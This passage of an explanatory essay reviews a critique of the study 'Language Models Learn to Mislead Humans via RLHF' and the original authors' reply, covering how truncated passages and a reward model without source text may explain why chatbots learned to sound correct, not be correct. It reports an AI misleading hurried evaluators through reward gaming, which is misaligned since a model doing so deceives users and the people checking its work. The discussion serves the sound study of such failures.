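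In a later re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training set-up account for much of the effect. According to the full version on ICLR Blogposts, the chatbot saw passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and supplied the full text in the version of the experiment that used Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models for the other two versions.

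In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, Wen's team defend the set-up as realistic because people with limited time can't check long sources either. The critics are right that the set-up is a poor model of how a careful developer would train a chatbot, so the effect is probably not the same size in ordinary RLHF. Even so, people in a hurry accepted more wrong answers from a model trained this way.

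The reply also partly applies to expert review. A reward model that scores an argument without the passage is much like a lawyer who approves a memo without opening the rulings. If developers trained a drafting tool on such approvals, it would learn what persuades someone who hasn't checked. In the re-examination, accuracy stayed close to guessing when the researchers kept the newer model but again withheld the full text.
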